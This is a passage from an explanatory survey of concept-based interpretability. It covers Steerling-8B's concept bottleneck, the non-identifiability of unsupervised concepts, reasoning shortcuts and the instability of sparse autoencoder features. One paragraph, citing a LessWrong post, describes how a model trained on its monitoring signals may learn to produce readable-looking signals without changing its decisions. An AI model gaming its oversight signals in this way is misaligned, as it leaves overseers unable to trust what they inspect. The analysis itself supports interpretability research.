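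Still, the result is plausible because discovered concepts outnumber named ones three to one and are trained to supply everything the named ones leave out. If most of a typical decision passes through discovered concepts, the 84% figure means that the residual is small, but not that a person can read most of the decision.

How much that matters depends on whether people can interpret the discovered concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) identifies them by listing the tokens that each one promotes most strongly. One promotes British spellings, another the word for "you" in six languages, and another the garbled characters produced by broken text encoding. These are sensible things for a language model to represent, and few people would have thought to include broken encoding in a list of concepts. On a coherence score computed from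 the model's own representations, most discovered concepts fall around 0.20–0.30 and most named ones around 0.35–0.45, with a lot of overlap. So the discovered concepts aren't noise, but they are probably harder to interpret than the named ones.

Even a named concept can be puzzling in use. In Morishige's test, the strongest named concept at the word "popular" was, as expected, one for "popular" and "famous", but at the word "Python" it was one associated with data types in program code.

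### What the residual hides

The design that Ismail and colleagues described in 2025 had no residual, so every score had to come from concepts. Guide Labs later trained a small model that way, and it did much worse than one with a residual. It reached about 31% instead of 36% on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage. The company therefore kept the residual in Steerling.

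That choice weakens the bottleneck. With the residual included, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, so the output is the same as it would be without the concept module. Suppose the model wrongly gave "tenancy law" an activation of 0.2 in the earlier example. The concept would contribute 0.4 instead of 1.8 to the score for "court", but the residual's contribution would rise by 1.4. The total would still be 4.0, so the explanation would change without affecting the decision. In Koh and colleagues' bird model, by contrast, a wrong concept value can change the answer.

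Removing the residual from the finished model is therefore a more informative test than the exact sum. Guide Labs did this and found only a small effect on several standard tests. Steerling can apparently rely mostly on the concepts, probably because it was often trained without the residual. This is good evidence that the concepts contain the information the model needs, but again it doesn't show how much of that information is in the named concepts and how much is in the discovered ones.

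Changing a concept by hand gives evidence about individual concepts. Morishige asked the model to continue a sentence about the most important thing to consider when renting an apartment, and it wrote about location and nearby schools. When Morishige turned the concept for legal relations between tenants and landlords up to 2.0, the model wrote about unpaid rent and eviction. At 3.0 or more, it produced repeated tokens.

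Guide Labs tested such steering more systematically on 72 randomly chosen concepts, by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state in earlier layers. After the main training, the less frequent concepts often failed to respond, and roughly a third never became active, however strong the steering. Describing the concept in the prompt gave a better balance of relevance and fluency, scoring 1.16 out of 2 compared with 1.02 for steering. The company then added short periods of training on responding to steering, which raised the steering score to 1.15. So the exact formula for the last step didn't make the model easy to control without this separate training.

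### Exact at the last step only

Steerling's concept module comes after 32 layers of ordinary neural network. A reader can see that the concept "tenancy law" added 1.8 to the score for "court", but not how the earlier layers computed the concept's value. They may have used the meaning of the sentence, or a shortcut such as the single word "landlord". This part of the computation is as opaque as in any other language model. In a SCoBot, a reader can trace the distance between paddle and ball to two positions on the screen.

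The layers also pass information from one position in the text to another before the concept module runs. A plan that the network forms early in a sentence could therefore influence later words without appearing as a concept. That would be a serious gap in an agent that works through many steps, because the most important part of its decision might happen well before it acts.

Guide Labs' partial remedy estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to an output. It gradually replaces a blank token with the actual word and adds up the resulting changes in the score. Steerling's training included many blanks, so the starting point is a normal input for the model. Ismail and colleagues apply the same method to a concept's activation, which could reveal, for example, that "tenancy law" depended almost entirely on the word "landlord". The method identifies which words mattered but not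 how the model's layers processed them.

Another criticism is that a model trained to look readable may only appear to be so. A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, calls the method an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signals that people use to monitor it. The model may learn to produce the right signals without changing how it makes decisions. In Steerling's case, a value labelled "law" could match the labels even if the concepts shown to the reader had no real effect on the output.

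Guide Labs' reply is in its definition of inherent interpretability, which applies to a particular kind of explanation and a particular set of changes to the model. Training must produce a model that meets five conditions:

1. The quantities in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. The explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it, to within a stated tolerance.
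3. The changes are of a kind that the model met in training.
4. The description of each quantity is accurate.
5. The quantities account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest.

The definition doesn't cover the earlier layers. Guide Labs says it isn't "a global claim about every neuron or attention head". Narrowing the claim is a fair answer to the complaint about opaque layers, as long as the model's users know how narrow it is.

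The definition also helps to assess the forum post's criticism. The concepts can affect the output, since changing a concept's value while holding the residual fixed changes the score by exactly the predicted amount. But the concepts' descriptions may still be inaccurate. Guide Labs gives the example of a value labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation would still predict the effect of changing that value, but its label would be incomplete.

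The evidence on this fourth condition is mixed. According to Guide Labs, Steerling detects named concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%, which means it gives a passage with the concept a higher value than a passage without it about 96 times in 100. But this measures agreement with the automatic labels. Mistral Small rated how well the words that each concept promotes match its name, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5. Neither measure would detect the extra information about gender, because a value can track sports well and still carry other information.

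The fourth condition also affects how to interpret the 84%. A discovered concept has no description until someone writes one, so under a strict reading of the definition, it shouldn't count towards the share people can understand until someone has checked what it means.

### Naming after discovery, and learning what a name means

Steerling's approach requires training a large model from scratch, but two recent methods for image models start from a network that is already trained. One of them, concept bottleneck sparse autoencoders, was presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. It starts with a dictionary of discovered features, removes those that are hard to interpret or have little effect when adjusted, and adds concepts users asked for that the dictionary lacked. The result, however, still describes a network that nobody designed to be readable.

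M-CBM, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, discovers concepts before naming them. It uses a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a trained image classifier. A language model that can interpret images then names the features and labels examples, and a new concept bottleneck learns from those labels. Because the concepts come from a network that already does the task, they are more likely to be sufficient for it than a list written in advance. The accuracy of the names depends on how well the language model recognises what the example images have in common. Unlike the names of Steerling's discovered concepts, however, these names are assigned before the final model makes any decisions.

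For agents, the closest comparison is GRAIL, by Shindo and colleagues, which combines naming and discovery within a single concept. People choose relations such as "close by", a language model supplies a rough general definition of each, and the agent adjusts it while playing, so experts no longer have to write a new definition for every game. But training changes what the name covers, so someone who reads "close by" in the agent's rules still has to check which distances make it true.

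## Why learning without concept labels guarantees no match with human concepts

GRAIL's agent starts from a definition of "close by" that people would recognise. Sparse autoencoders and bottlenecks without labels have no such starting point, so Delfosse and colleagues warn that there is "no guarantee" that concepts learned this way will be human-aligned. Mathematically, when a training goal doesn't specify concepts, many different sets of concepts can achieve exactly the same score, so the score doesn't favour the human set.

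### Two concepts and a 45-degree turn

Dictionary learning approximates the activations A by ZD, the codes times the directions. For any invertible matrix R,

(ZR)(R⁻¹D) = ZD,

so the codes ZR and the directions R⁻¹D reconstruct the activations exactly as well as Z and D do.

Suppose a Pong network has a layer of two neurons. One neuron's activation is the ball's height above the middle of the screen, and the other's is the paddle's height. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two concepts are the two heights. In a frame with the ball at 3 and the paddle at 1, the codes are (3, 1).

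Now turn the directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The codes for the same frame become 2.83 and −1.41, and the reconstruction is

2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) − 1.41 × (−0.71, 0.71) = (3, 1),

apart from rounding. The new concepts are the sum of the two heights and the paddle's height minus the ball's, each divided by √2. The sum is not a quantity that players talk about. The difference is the vertical distance between paddle and ball, which is one of the named concepts in SCoBots. Any other angle gives another pair of concepts with the same reconstruction.

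The choice of concepts changes what an intervention does. Setting the ball's height to zero gives (0, 1), so the ball moves to the middle and the paddle stays where it was. Setting the sum to zero gives (1, −1), which moves both the ball and the paddle. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives this as a reason to doubt interventions on discovered concepts, since the same change to "concept 1" can have different effects in models from separate training runs.

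Even infinitely many frames would not determine the angle. In one of Squires and Ravikumar's examples, the concepts are independent, follow bell curves of equal width, and produce the activations through a matrix G. The distribution of the activations then depends on G only through the product GGᵀ. If R is a rotation, replacing G with GR gives a different set of concepts but the same distribution, because GR(GR)ᵀ = GRRᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ.

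### Locatello's theorem

Bell curves are a special case, because two independent ones of equal width look the same from every angle. Two independent quantities that are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 fill a square, and a rotation of the square is visible. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a result that covers such cases too. In the paper, a representation is disentangled if a change in one of the real factors behind the data changes only one number in the representation.

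Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be the real factors, with d > 1, and let them be independent, so that p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). The theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the possible values of z onto those same values, for which

- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every point u;
- P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u.

The condition on the derivatives means that changing any one factor changes every output of f. The condition on the probabilities means that f(z) has the same distribution as z.

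One can build such a function for the square from the 45-degree turn. The function stretches each factor until it follows a bell curve, turns the pair, and squeezes both numbers back to between 0 and 1. It takes (0.84, 0.50) to (0.76, 0.24) and leaves (0.50, 0.50) unchanged. Lowering only the first factor from 0.84 to 0.50 therefore changes both outputs.

Two worlds can produce the same images equally often even though their real factors differ. Suppose the factors are z in one world and f(z) in the other, where the process that draws the images undoes f first. A method that learns from images alone must learn the same representation in both worlds, so that representation is entangled in at least one of them.

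The theorem assumes nothing about how factors are turned into images. Locatello and colleagues write that the task isn't necessarily impossible in practice, because real data may have a structure that a method can exploit. They conclude that a method needs assumptions about the model, so that training settles on particular solutions, and about the data, so that those solutions are the real factors. They also recount an older result that a method can recover the factors, assuming they are independent, don't follow bell curves, and mix linearly. With nonlinear mixing, independence is no longer enough.

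Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets with 50 random starts for each setting. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. Some models were well disentangled, but they found no way to identify those models without the true factor labels. Anyone who trains many models to find one with the human concepts may therefore still need labels to pick it out.

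### What narrows the choice

Every practical method adds conditions that exclude some solutions. Non-negative matrix factorisation, for example, would rule out the turned Pong concepts because one of the codes is negative (−1.41).

Sparsity rules out more alternatives. Suppose codes can be negative and training penalises the sum of their absolute values. For the frame (3, 1), the penalty is 4 for the two heights and 4.24 for the turned concepts, so it favours the heights. But for a frame with both ball and paddle at 1, the penalty is 2 for the heights and only 1.41 for the turned concepts, because the difference is zero. An agent that plays well keeps its paddle roughly level with the ball, so such frames could easily be the majority. Training would then select the sum and the difference, so sparsity would fix the angle, but neither concept would be the ball's height.

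There is a simple condition for sparse codes to be unique. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical rule that if each input uses at most m directions and

spark(D) > 2m,

then each input has only one possible set of codes. The earlier dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) has a spark of 3. With one direction per input, the codes are unique. With two, they are not, which is why the activations (1.2, 1.6) had two exact descriptions.

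That rule assumes that the dictionary is already known and the reconstruction is exact. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) drops the assumption of exactness and proves that, for some dictionaries, every continuous sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different concepts for some inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same directions but detect different concepts in the same frame, which is the difference that matters to someone inspecting a decision.

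Nelson and colleagues also give conditions under which both directions and codes are nearly unique, up to their order and sign. The reconstruction must be good and the data dense. Concepts must occur in varied combinations, since nothing can separate two that always appear together. Finally, the directions must be distinct enough that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ. This must hold for every set of codes z that uses only the concepts active in some pair of inputs. Two nearly identical directions would violate it, because codes of 1 and −1 would almost cancel out and make the middle term close to zero.

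Nelson and colleagues use "identifiable" to mean that independent training runs give nearly the same result. They call this a prerequisite for finding the true concepts. It doesn't guarantee finding them, because every run could learn the sum and difference of two concepts instead of the concepts themselves.

Data from several environments can also help. Suppose the two heights vary independently and equally in ordinary Pong, but in a modified game the ball's height has four times the variance. The sum and difference of the heights are uncorrelated in the ordinary game but have a correlation of −0.6 in the modified one, while the heights themselves are uncorrelated in both. A method that requires uncorrelated concepts in both games can therefore reject the 45-degree turn, but it must assume that the real concepts stay uncorrelated when the game changes.

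A few labels would be an even more direct way to find R. In this noiseless example with two concepts, knowing both heights in two suitable frames determines R completely.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Task labels, such as the correct action for each frame, often fail to ensure that a model learns the right concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using models in which a neural network extracts concepts from an input and a rule written by people computes the answer. Training usually checks only the answer, so a model can learn wrong concepts that still produce right answers. This is called a reasoning shortcut.

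Take a model that sees images of two bits and must output their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

| Bits in the image | Correct answer | Bits the network reads | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The model always answers correctly, although it misreads every bit. The table covers all possible inputs, so more training data would not expose the error. A network that reads both bits together can map the four inputs to four readings in 4⁴ = 256 ways. Of these, 16 always give the correct answer, and all but one of the 16 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each bit separately and in the same way, the only remaining shortcut is to invert both bits. Changing the task to adding the bits removes that shortcut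 too, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums.

Digit addition can have shortcuts too if there are few training examples. Marconato and colleagues imagine a model trained on two pairs of handwritten digits: 4 and 5, with the answer 9, and 3 and 2, with the answer 5. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both answers right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding the pairs 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes the problem. The pair of fives forces the network to read 5 correctly, and the other sums then force it to read 3, 4 and 2 correctly.

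Another remedy is to train on several tasks at once. Marconato and colleagues suggest asking for the product as well as the sum. Sums and products don't depend on order, so a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets everything right. Their statement that only the correct reading fits the two original pairs is therefore not quite right, which shows how easy shortcuts are to miss even in an example with four digits. A third label for whether the first digit is larger would rule out the swaps.

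The same ambiguity can affect a driving system. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports a red light whenever either one is present will always stop correctly, but its explanation will be wrong whenever it stops for a pedestrian. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on with a pedestrian in the road.

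Agents that learn from rewards have this problem too. Marconato and colleagues describe a game where the agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door. The reward is the same whichever item comes first, so the agent's network may swap the two concepts. This doesn't hurt its play, but it can cause problems if the agent later needs the same concepts for a different task. In Pong, an unlabelled concept that tracks the opponent's paddle could be mistaken for the ball's height, because the two nearly always move together.

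### When people can repair the names

With discovered concepts, an inverted reading need not be a serious error. Someone who sees that a concept is active for images of 0 can call it "zero", and the concept then has the right name. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, define which differences are harmless in this way. If g is the list of true concept values, a model's concepts c have the intended meaning when

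c = ψ(Pg),

where P changes the order of the concepts and ψ relabels the values of each one separately and reversibly. For a continuous concept such as height, switching from pixels to centimetres would be a harmless relabelling. The part of the model that computes the answer must also undo these changes and then apply the correct rule.

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that training on task labels alone can recover such concepts under four conditions:

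1. Each input determines the true concept values.
2. Those values determine the answer.
3. The model can't make an answer more probable by dividing its bets between two readings that lead to different answers.
4. No shortcut fits the training data.

If these conditions hold, every model that fits the data as well as possible has the intended meaning. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, especially if the model also learns the rule, as most concept bottlenecks do. For a task in which the model must tell whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 with a learned one.

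The researchers also trained models on the full range of digits. Before scoring, they matched the learned concepts to the true digits as well as possible. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Model and task | Answers | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck without concept labels, sum | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Bottleneck without concept labels, odd or even | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Model with the correct rule built in, odd or even | 0.99 | 0.43 |

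The bottleneck learned the digits almost perfectly without concept labels when it had to predict their sum, a task with no shortcuts, but it learned almost nothing about individual digits when it only had to tell odd sums from even ones. Building in the correct rule helped but wasn't enough.

In the matching step, which names the concepts after training, an algorithm looks for the one-to-one pairing of learned and true concepts that agrees best. If a network always reads 4 as 8 and 8 as 4, the pairing corrects the names completely. It can't correct a network that reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, because 2, 4, 6 and 8 then have the same concept value, and renaming that value can't restore the distinctions between them.

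A person could still give the merged value an accurate name, such as "even digit", or "reason to stop" in the driving example. But nobody could use "reason to stop" to check whether the car had detected a pedestrian, or to correct the car's representation of the pedestrian without also changing its representation of the light.

Some training methods discourage merging. If the model has to redraw the input from its concepts, it can't give 2 and 4 the same value without drawing one of them badly. Contrastive learning, which CURL uses, pushes different inputs apart. It reduced merging in Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments but didn't make the digits more accurate. A model can keep ten digits separate and still have them in the wrong order, which can be fixed by renaming them. It can also sort images by something other than the digit, in which case renaming doesn't help.

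Bad concepts can also hide a bad rule. In another experiment, a bottleneck was trained on every combination of odd and even digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. It scored 0.99 on the familiar combinations but 0.01 on the missing one. Bortolotti and colleagues describe a shortcut that would behave this way, in which the model reduces each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtracts the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every combination in training, but −1 for the missing one.

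### "No guarantee", "unlikely" and "impossible"

"No guarantee" here means only that at least one solution fits the training goal as well as the human concepts do, but doesn't match them. One counterexample is enough to prove this, and the 45-degree turn and the inverted bits are both counterexamples.

How likely a match is depends on which solution training tends to reach. Of the 16 readings that solve XOR, 15 are wrong, but this doesn't mean the chance of learning a wrong one is 94%, because training doesn't choose among them at random. Bortolotti and colleagues suspect that it favours simple solutions. In the odd-or-even task, the simple solution is to merge digits. In chess, the useful solution and the human one may largely coincide, since probes found many human concepts in AlphaZero's activations. Marconato and colleagues report that shortcuts occur in many benchmarks but say that their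 frequency in real applications is hard to gauge.

Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, go further and call unsupervised approaches "by definition low-trust and less reliable overall", because nobody controls which concepts they learn. These approaches do lack that control by definition, but they can still be reliable, as the bottleneck that learned the digits from their sums shows.

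None of these proofs shows that a match is impossible, which would require that no solution contain the human concepts. In the Pong example, the ball's height and the paddle's height remain among the solutions. Locatello and colleagues do use the word "impossible", but for a method that must work without any assumptions about the model or the data. Delfosse and colleagues are therefore right to say that there is no guarantee, and that the concepts may still turn out to be human-aligned.

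### Assumptions that would give a guarantee

The solution can be unique if the mixing is linear and the mixed factors don't follow bell curves, if the directions are sparse and distinct, or if the task has no shortcuts, provided the relevant theorem's other conditions hold. Researchers can check some of these assumptions. Nelson and colleagues can measure how distinct a trained autoencoder's directions are. Marconato and colleagues describe a program, countrss, that estimates the number of shortcuts in a task before anyone trains a model. But the program needs the task's rule and a list of the true concepts, and people usually turn to discovery because they have no such list.

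Even a unique solution may not match human concepts. The conditions for sparse autoencoders ensure only that separate training runs reach nearly the same solution. The results on linear mixing and on tasks without shortcuts are stronger, because they show that a method can recover the factors assumed to have produced the data. But if people use different factors, the method will reliably recover ones that don't match theirs.

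*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that matching human concepts without labels is a major challenge. One term in its training goal is called "Alignment", a name that makes this problem easy to overlook. The term pushes each concept to be either present or absent in an image, and to be present in a set share of images, such as 20%. Both "has wings" and "has a slightly green background" might meet that requirement.

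Concept labels fix the mismatch because people use them to specify each concept directly. In the worst case, though, a flexible network needs labels for every combination of concepts, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. Marconato and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer labels, in which people label a few typical examples of each concept and the network assigns new inputs to the nearest ones. If the examples of each concept form a separate cluster inside the network, one labelled example per concept is guaranteed to reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full labelling would. This assumption can fail, as it did in Pravetz's Breakout agent, where frames with the ball travelling in opposite directions ended up in the same cluster.

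## How close discovered concepts come to human ones when measured

The theorems show that discovered concepts may fail to match human ones, but not how often this happens. Researchers have tried to measure it, mostly in language models and image classifiers rather than in agents. Their studies test three properties that people easily confuse:

- A concept is reproducible if separate training runs find it.
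- It is understandable if someone can describe it well enough to predict when it will be active.
- It is human-aligned, as before, if it varies with the corresponding human concept.

A concept can be reproducible and understandable without being human-aligned. For instance, every training run on Pong might find a concept that tracks the opponent's paddle, and people might name it "the ball is high". That name would be wrong, but it would predict the concept's activity almost perfectly because the opponent's paddle follows the ball.

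### Training the same autoencoder twice

To test reproducibility, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both used the same text in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Each autoencoder learned 32,768 directions, called features.

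The features come in no particular order, so the researchers first paired them up. They measured how alike two features were by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. An algorithm found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. The researchers did this once for the encoder weights, which detect a feature, and once for the decoder directions, which rebuild the activations. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

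By this rule, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. In a larger test on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the proportion of features found in just one. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one still appeared in none of the others.

The threshold of 0.7 is fairly generous because it allows directions to be about 45 degrees apart. In the earlier Pong example, the directions for the ball's height and for the sum of the two heights have a similarity of 0.71, so they would count as the same feature.

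Still, some of the features that only one autoencoder found were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model's description of this feature predicted which passages would activate it with 86.5% accuracy. The most similar feature in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss concepts that people would recognise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a network's activations, but does not give a complete list of the features the network uses.

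The amount of training data also affects which features an autoencoder finds. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, the share of features that matched rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, and scores on most other tests did not improve steadily with more data. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same features.

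### What the unstable features contribute

If two autoencoders differ only in unimportant features, the difference may not matter much for inspection. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 autoencoders trained on the language model GPT-2 that again differed only in their starting weights. For each of the 16,384 features in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a similar direction.

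On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Around 52% of the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). The 75% average corresponds to Paulo and Belrose's 42% and 30%, and is higher partly because the dictionary was smaller and the matching rule ignored the encoder weights.

The researchers then switched off features from each group, including four times as many unstable ones to make the comparison fair, since unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions of the next token. The two groups also responded to different things. "Substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4%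 and 32%, respectively.

Individual unstable features rarely came back, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. The 45-degree turn would have this effect on a larger scale, with each run learning different directions within the same region. To check that this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers note that this does not prove that all unstable features in real models arise in the same way.

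These results make seed dependence look less serious than the 30% figure does. But they are average effects over ordinary text, and a feature that is rarely active could still determine a rare and important action. Someone inspecting an agent would also need several training runs to identify the stable features. Features depend less on the seed in the older type of autoencoder, which penalises the sum of the codes. It had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but at a similar sparsity it captured 83% of the variation in the activations instead of 89%.

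### Comparing trained features with random ones

A description that predicts when a feature is active is good evidence that people can understand the feature. It is weaker evidence that training the autoencoder discovered something, because random features might do nearly as well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on the language model Gemma-2-2B using what they call "soft-frozen" autoencoders. They started each feature with a random direction and kept its cosine similarity to that direction at 0.8 or higher throughout training.

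| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions in predicting activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature in detecting a labelled category | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The test with labelled categories is the only one in the table that compares features directly with human annotations. For each category, such as a person's profession, a text's language or a news story's topic, the test picks the feature that best separates labelled examples. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will fit a category by chance. At one setting, an autoencoder with completely fixed decoder directions scored 0.70, the same as a trained one.

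"Soft-frozen" features are less random than the name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. Two unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen autoencoders had plenty of room to learn. When the researchers fixed the decoder directions completely, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general, which seems right.

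Their other experiment gives more reason to doubt autoencoders, because the correct features were known. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four found the common features and missed the rare ones, yet they captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. When every feature was equally common, the fourth design, called TopK, recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none. Recovery therefore depends heavily on the design and the data, and the reconstruction score doesn't show which autoencoder has succeeded.

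As a different control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of its features could still score well even though the network had learned nothing, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Reproducibility was therefore better than understandability at distinguishing a trained network from a random one.

### Named concepts as a yardstick

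None of this shows directly how close a dictionary comes to a set of human concepts. Rocchi–Henry and colleagues compare the two by training a concept bottleneck and a sparse autoencoder on the same activations. The bottleneck supplies one direction for each named concept, and the autoencoder supplies the discovered directions. In both, concept values can't be negative, so combining concepts means adding positive amounts of their directions. Everything that a dictionary D of c directions can build in this way is its concept cone:

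C_D = {α₁D₁ + … + α_cD_c, with every αⱼ ≥ 0}.

With two directions in a plane, the cone is the wedge between them.

For each named direction v, the researchers look for the amounts α that minimise

‖v − Σ αⱼDⱼ‖² + λ Σ αⱼ,

where the second term favours using few discovered directions. If the remaining error is near zero, the named concept lies inside the discovered cone. They also calculate coverage, which is the total squared length of the rebuilt named directions divided by the total squared length of the originals.

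Suppose the discovered directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The named concept (0.8, 0.6) lies in the wedge between them, because it equals 0.35 times the first plus 0.75 times the second. The named concept (0, 1) lies outside it, and its best approximation is (0.48, 0.64), with an error of 0.6. Ignoring the λ term, the coverage of the two named concepts is (1 + 0.64)/2 = 0.82.

Coverage can be high even when no discovered concept matches a named one. The direction (0.8, 0.6) is fully covered but isn't in the dictionary. Random directions can also give high coverage. Three directions spread evenly around a circle form a cone that contains the whole plane.

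Rocchi–Henry and colleagues saw this effect when they compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones. The table gives coverage and two other measures. "Predictability" is the R² of a linear formula that predicts the named concepts' values from the discovered ones, where 1 is perfect. "Directional match" is the correlation between a discovered direction and the named direction most like it, averaged over all discovered directions. Each cell gives the value for the trained autoencoder, followed by the value for the untrained one.

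| Image network and photographs | Coverage | Predictability | Directional match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.24 / 0.66 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.10 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2, birds | 0.28 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.33 / 0.10 |
| ViT, general photographs | 0.01 / 0.91 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.07 |

Training improved predictability and directional match in all three cases, which is evidence that it brings discovered concepts closer to named ones. But predictability improved only slightly in the bird case, where an untrained autoencoder already reached 0.86. Most of the trained autoencoder's score there therefore reflects information already in the network's activations. A person could use this information only through the formula, which the researchers had to fit to the named concepts' values.

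A directional match of 0.10 is low but hard to interpret, because the average includes every discovered direction, and many of them may represent something that isn't on the named list. Finding the discovered direction closest to each named concept would be more informative.

The measure is also limited by its named directions, which can come from human annotations or language models. Rocchi–Henry and colleagues treat these directions as a sign of what people would find desirable, not as the truth about the images.

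Cosine similarity and cones also assume that a direction represents the same concept at every strength of activation. Hewitt (2026) gives a counterexample in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Adding a single learned direction to a language model's activations steered the model towards four different tasks, depending on the amount added. If this is common, finding the same direction in two autoencoders does not establish which concept it represents.

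### Human concepts in a chess network

Chess gives a more direct test because experts have labelled positions with strategic concepts. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues found many human concepts in AlphaZero. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues later studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead.

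The researchers drew on a set of 1,500 labelled positions and chose six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts. They trained three kinds of classifier to detect each concept from the network's activations at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of 18. The best kind, adapted from the concept vectors of Schut and colleagues, reached 77–86% accuracy. Accuracy was as high as about 85% in the early layers but had typically fallen to 50–65% by layer 15. Guessing would give 50% if half the positions contained the concept.

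Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers, which are closest to the choice of a move, drift towards "alien" representations. The figures also fit a less dramatic explanation. The network's input describes where every piece stands, and its early layers are still close to that input. A classifier could therefore work out from the squares whether a knight is on an outpost, even if the network never formed the concept. Running the same classifiers on an untrained network would show how much of the 85% comes from the board. The network may also use a concept in the middle layers to choose a move and then discard it.

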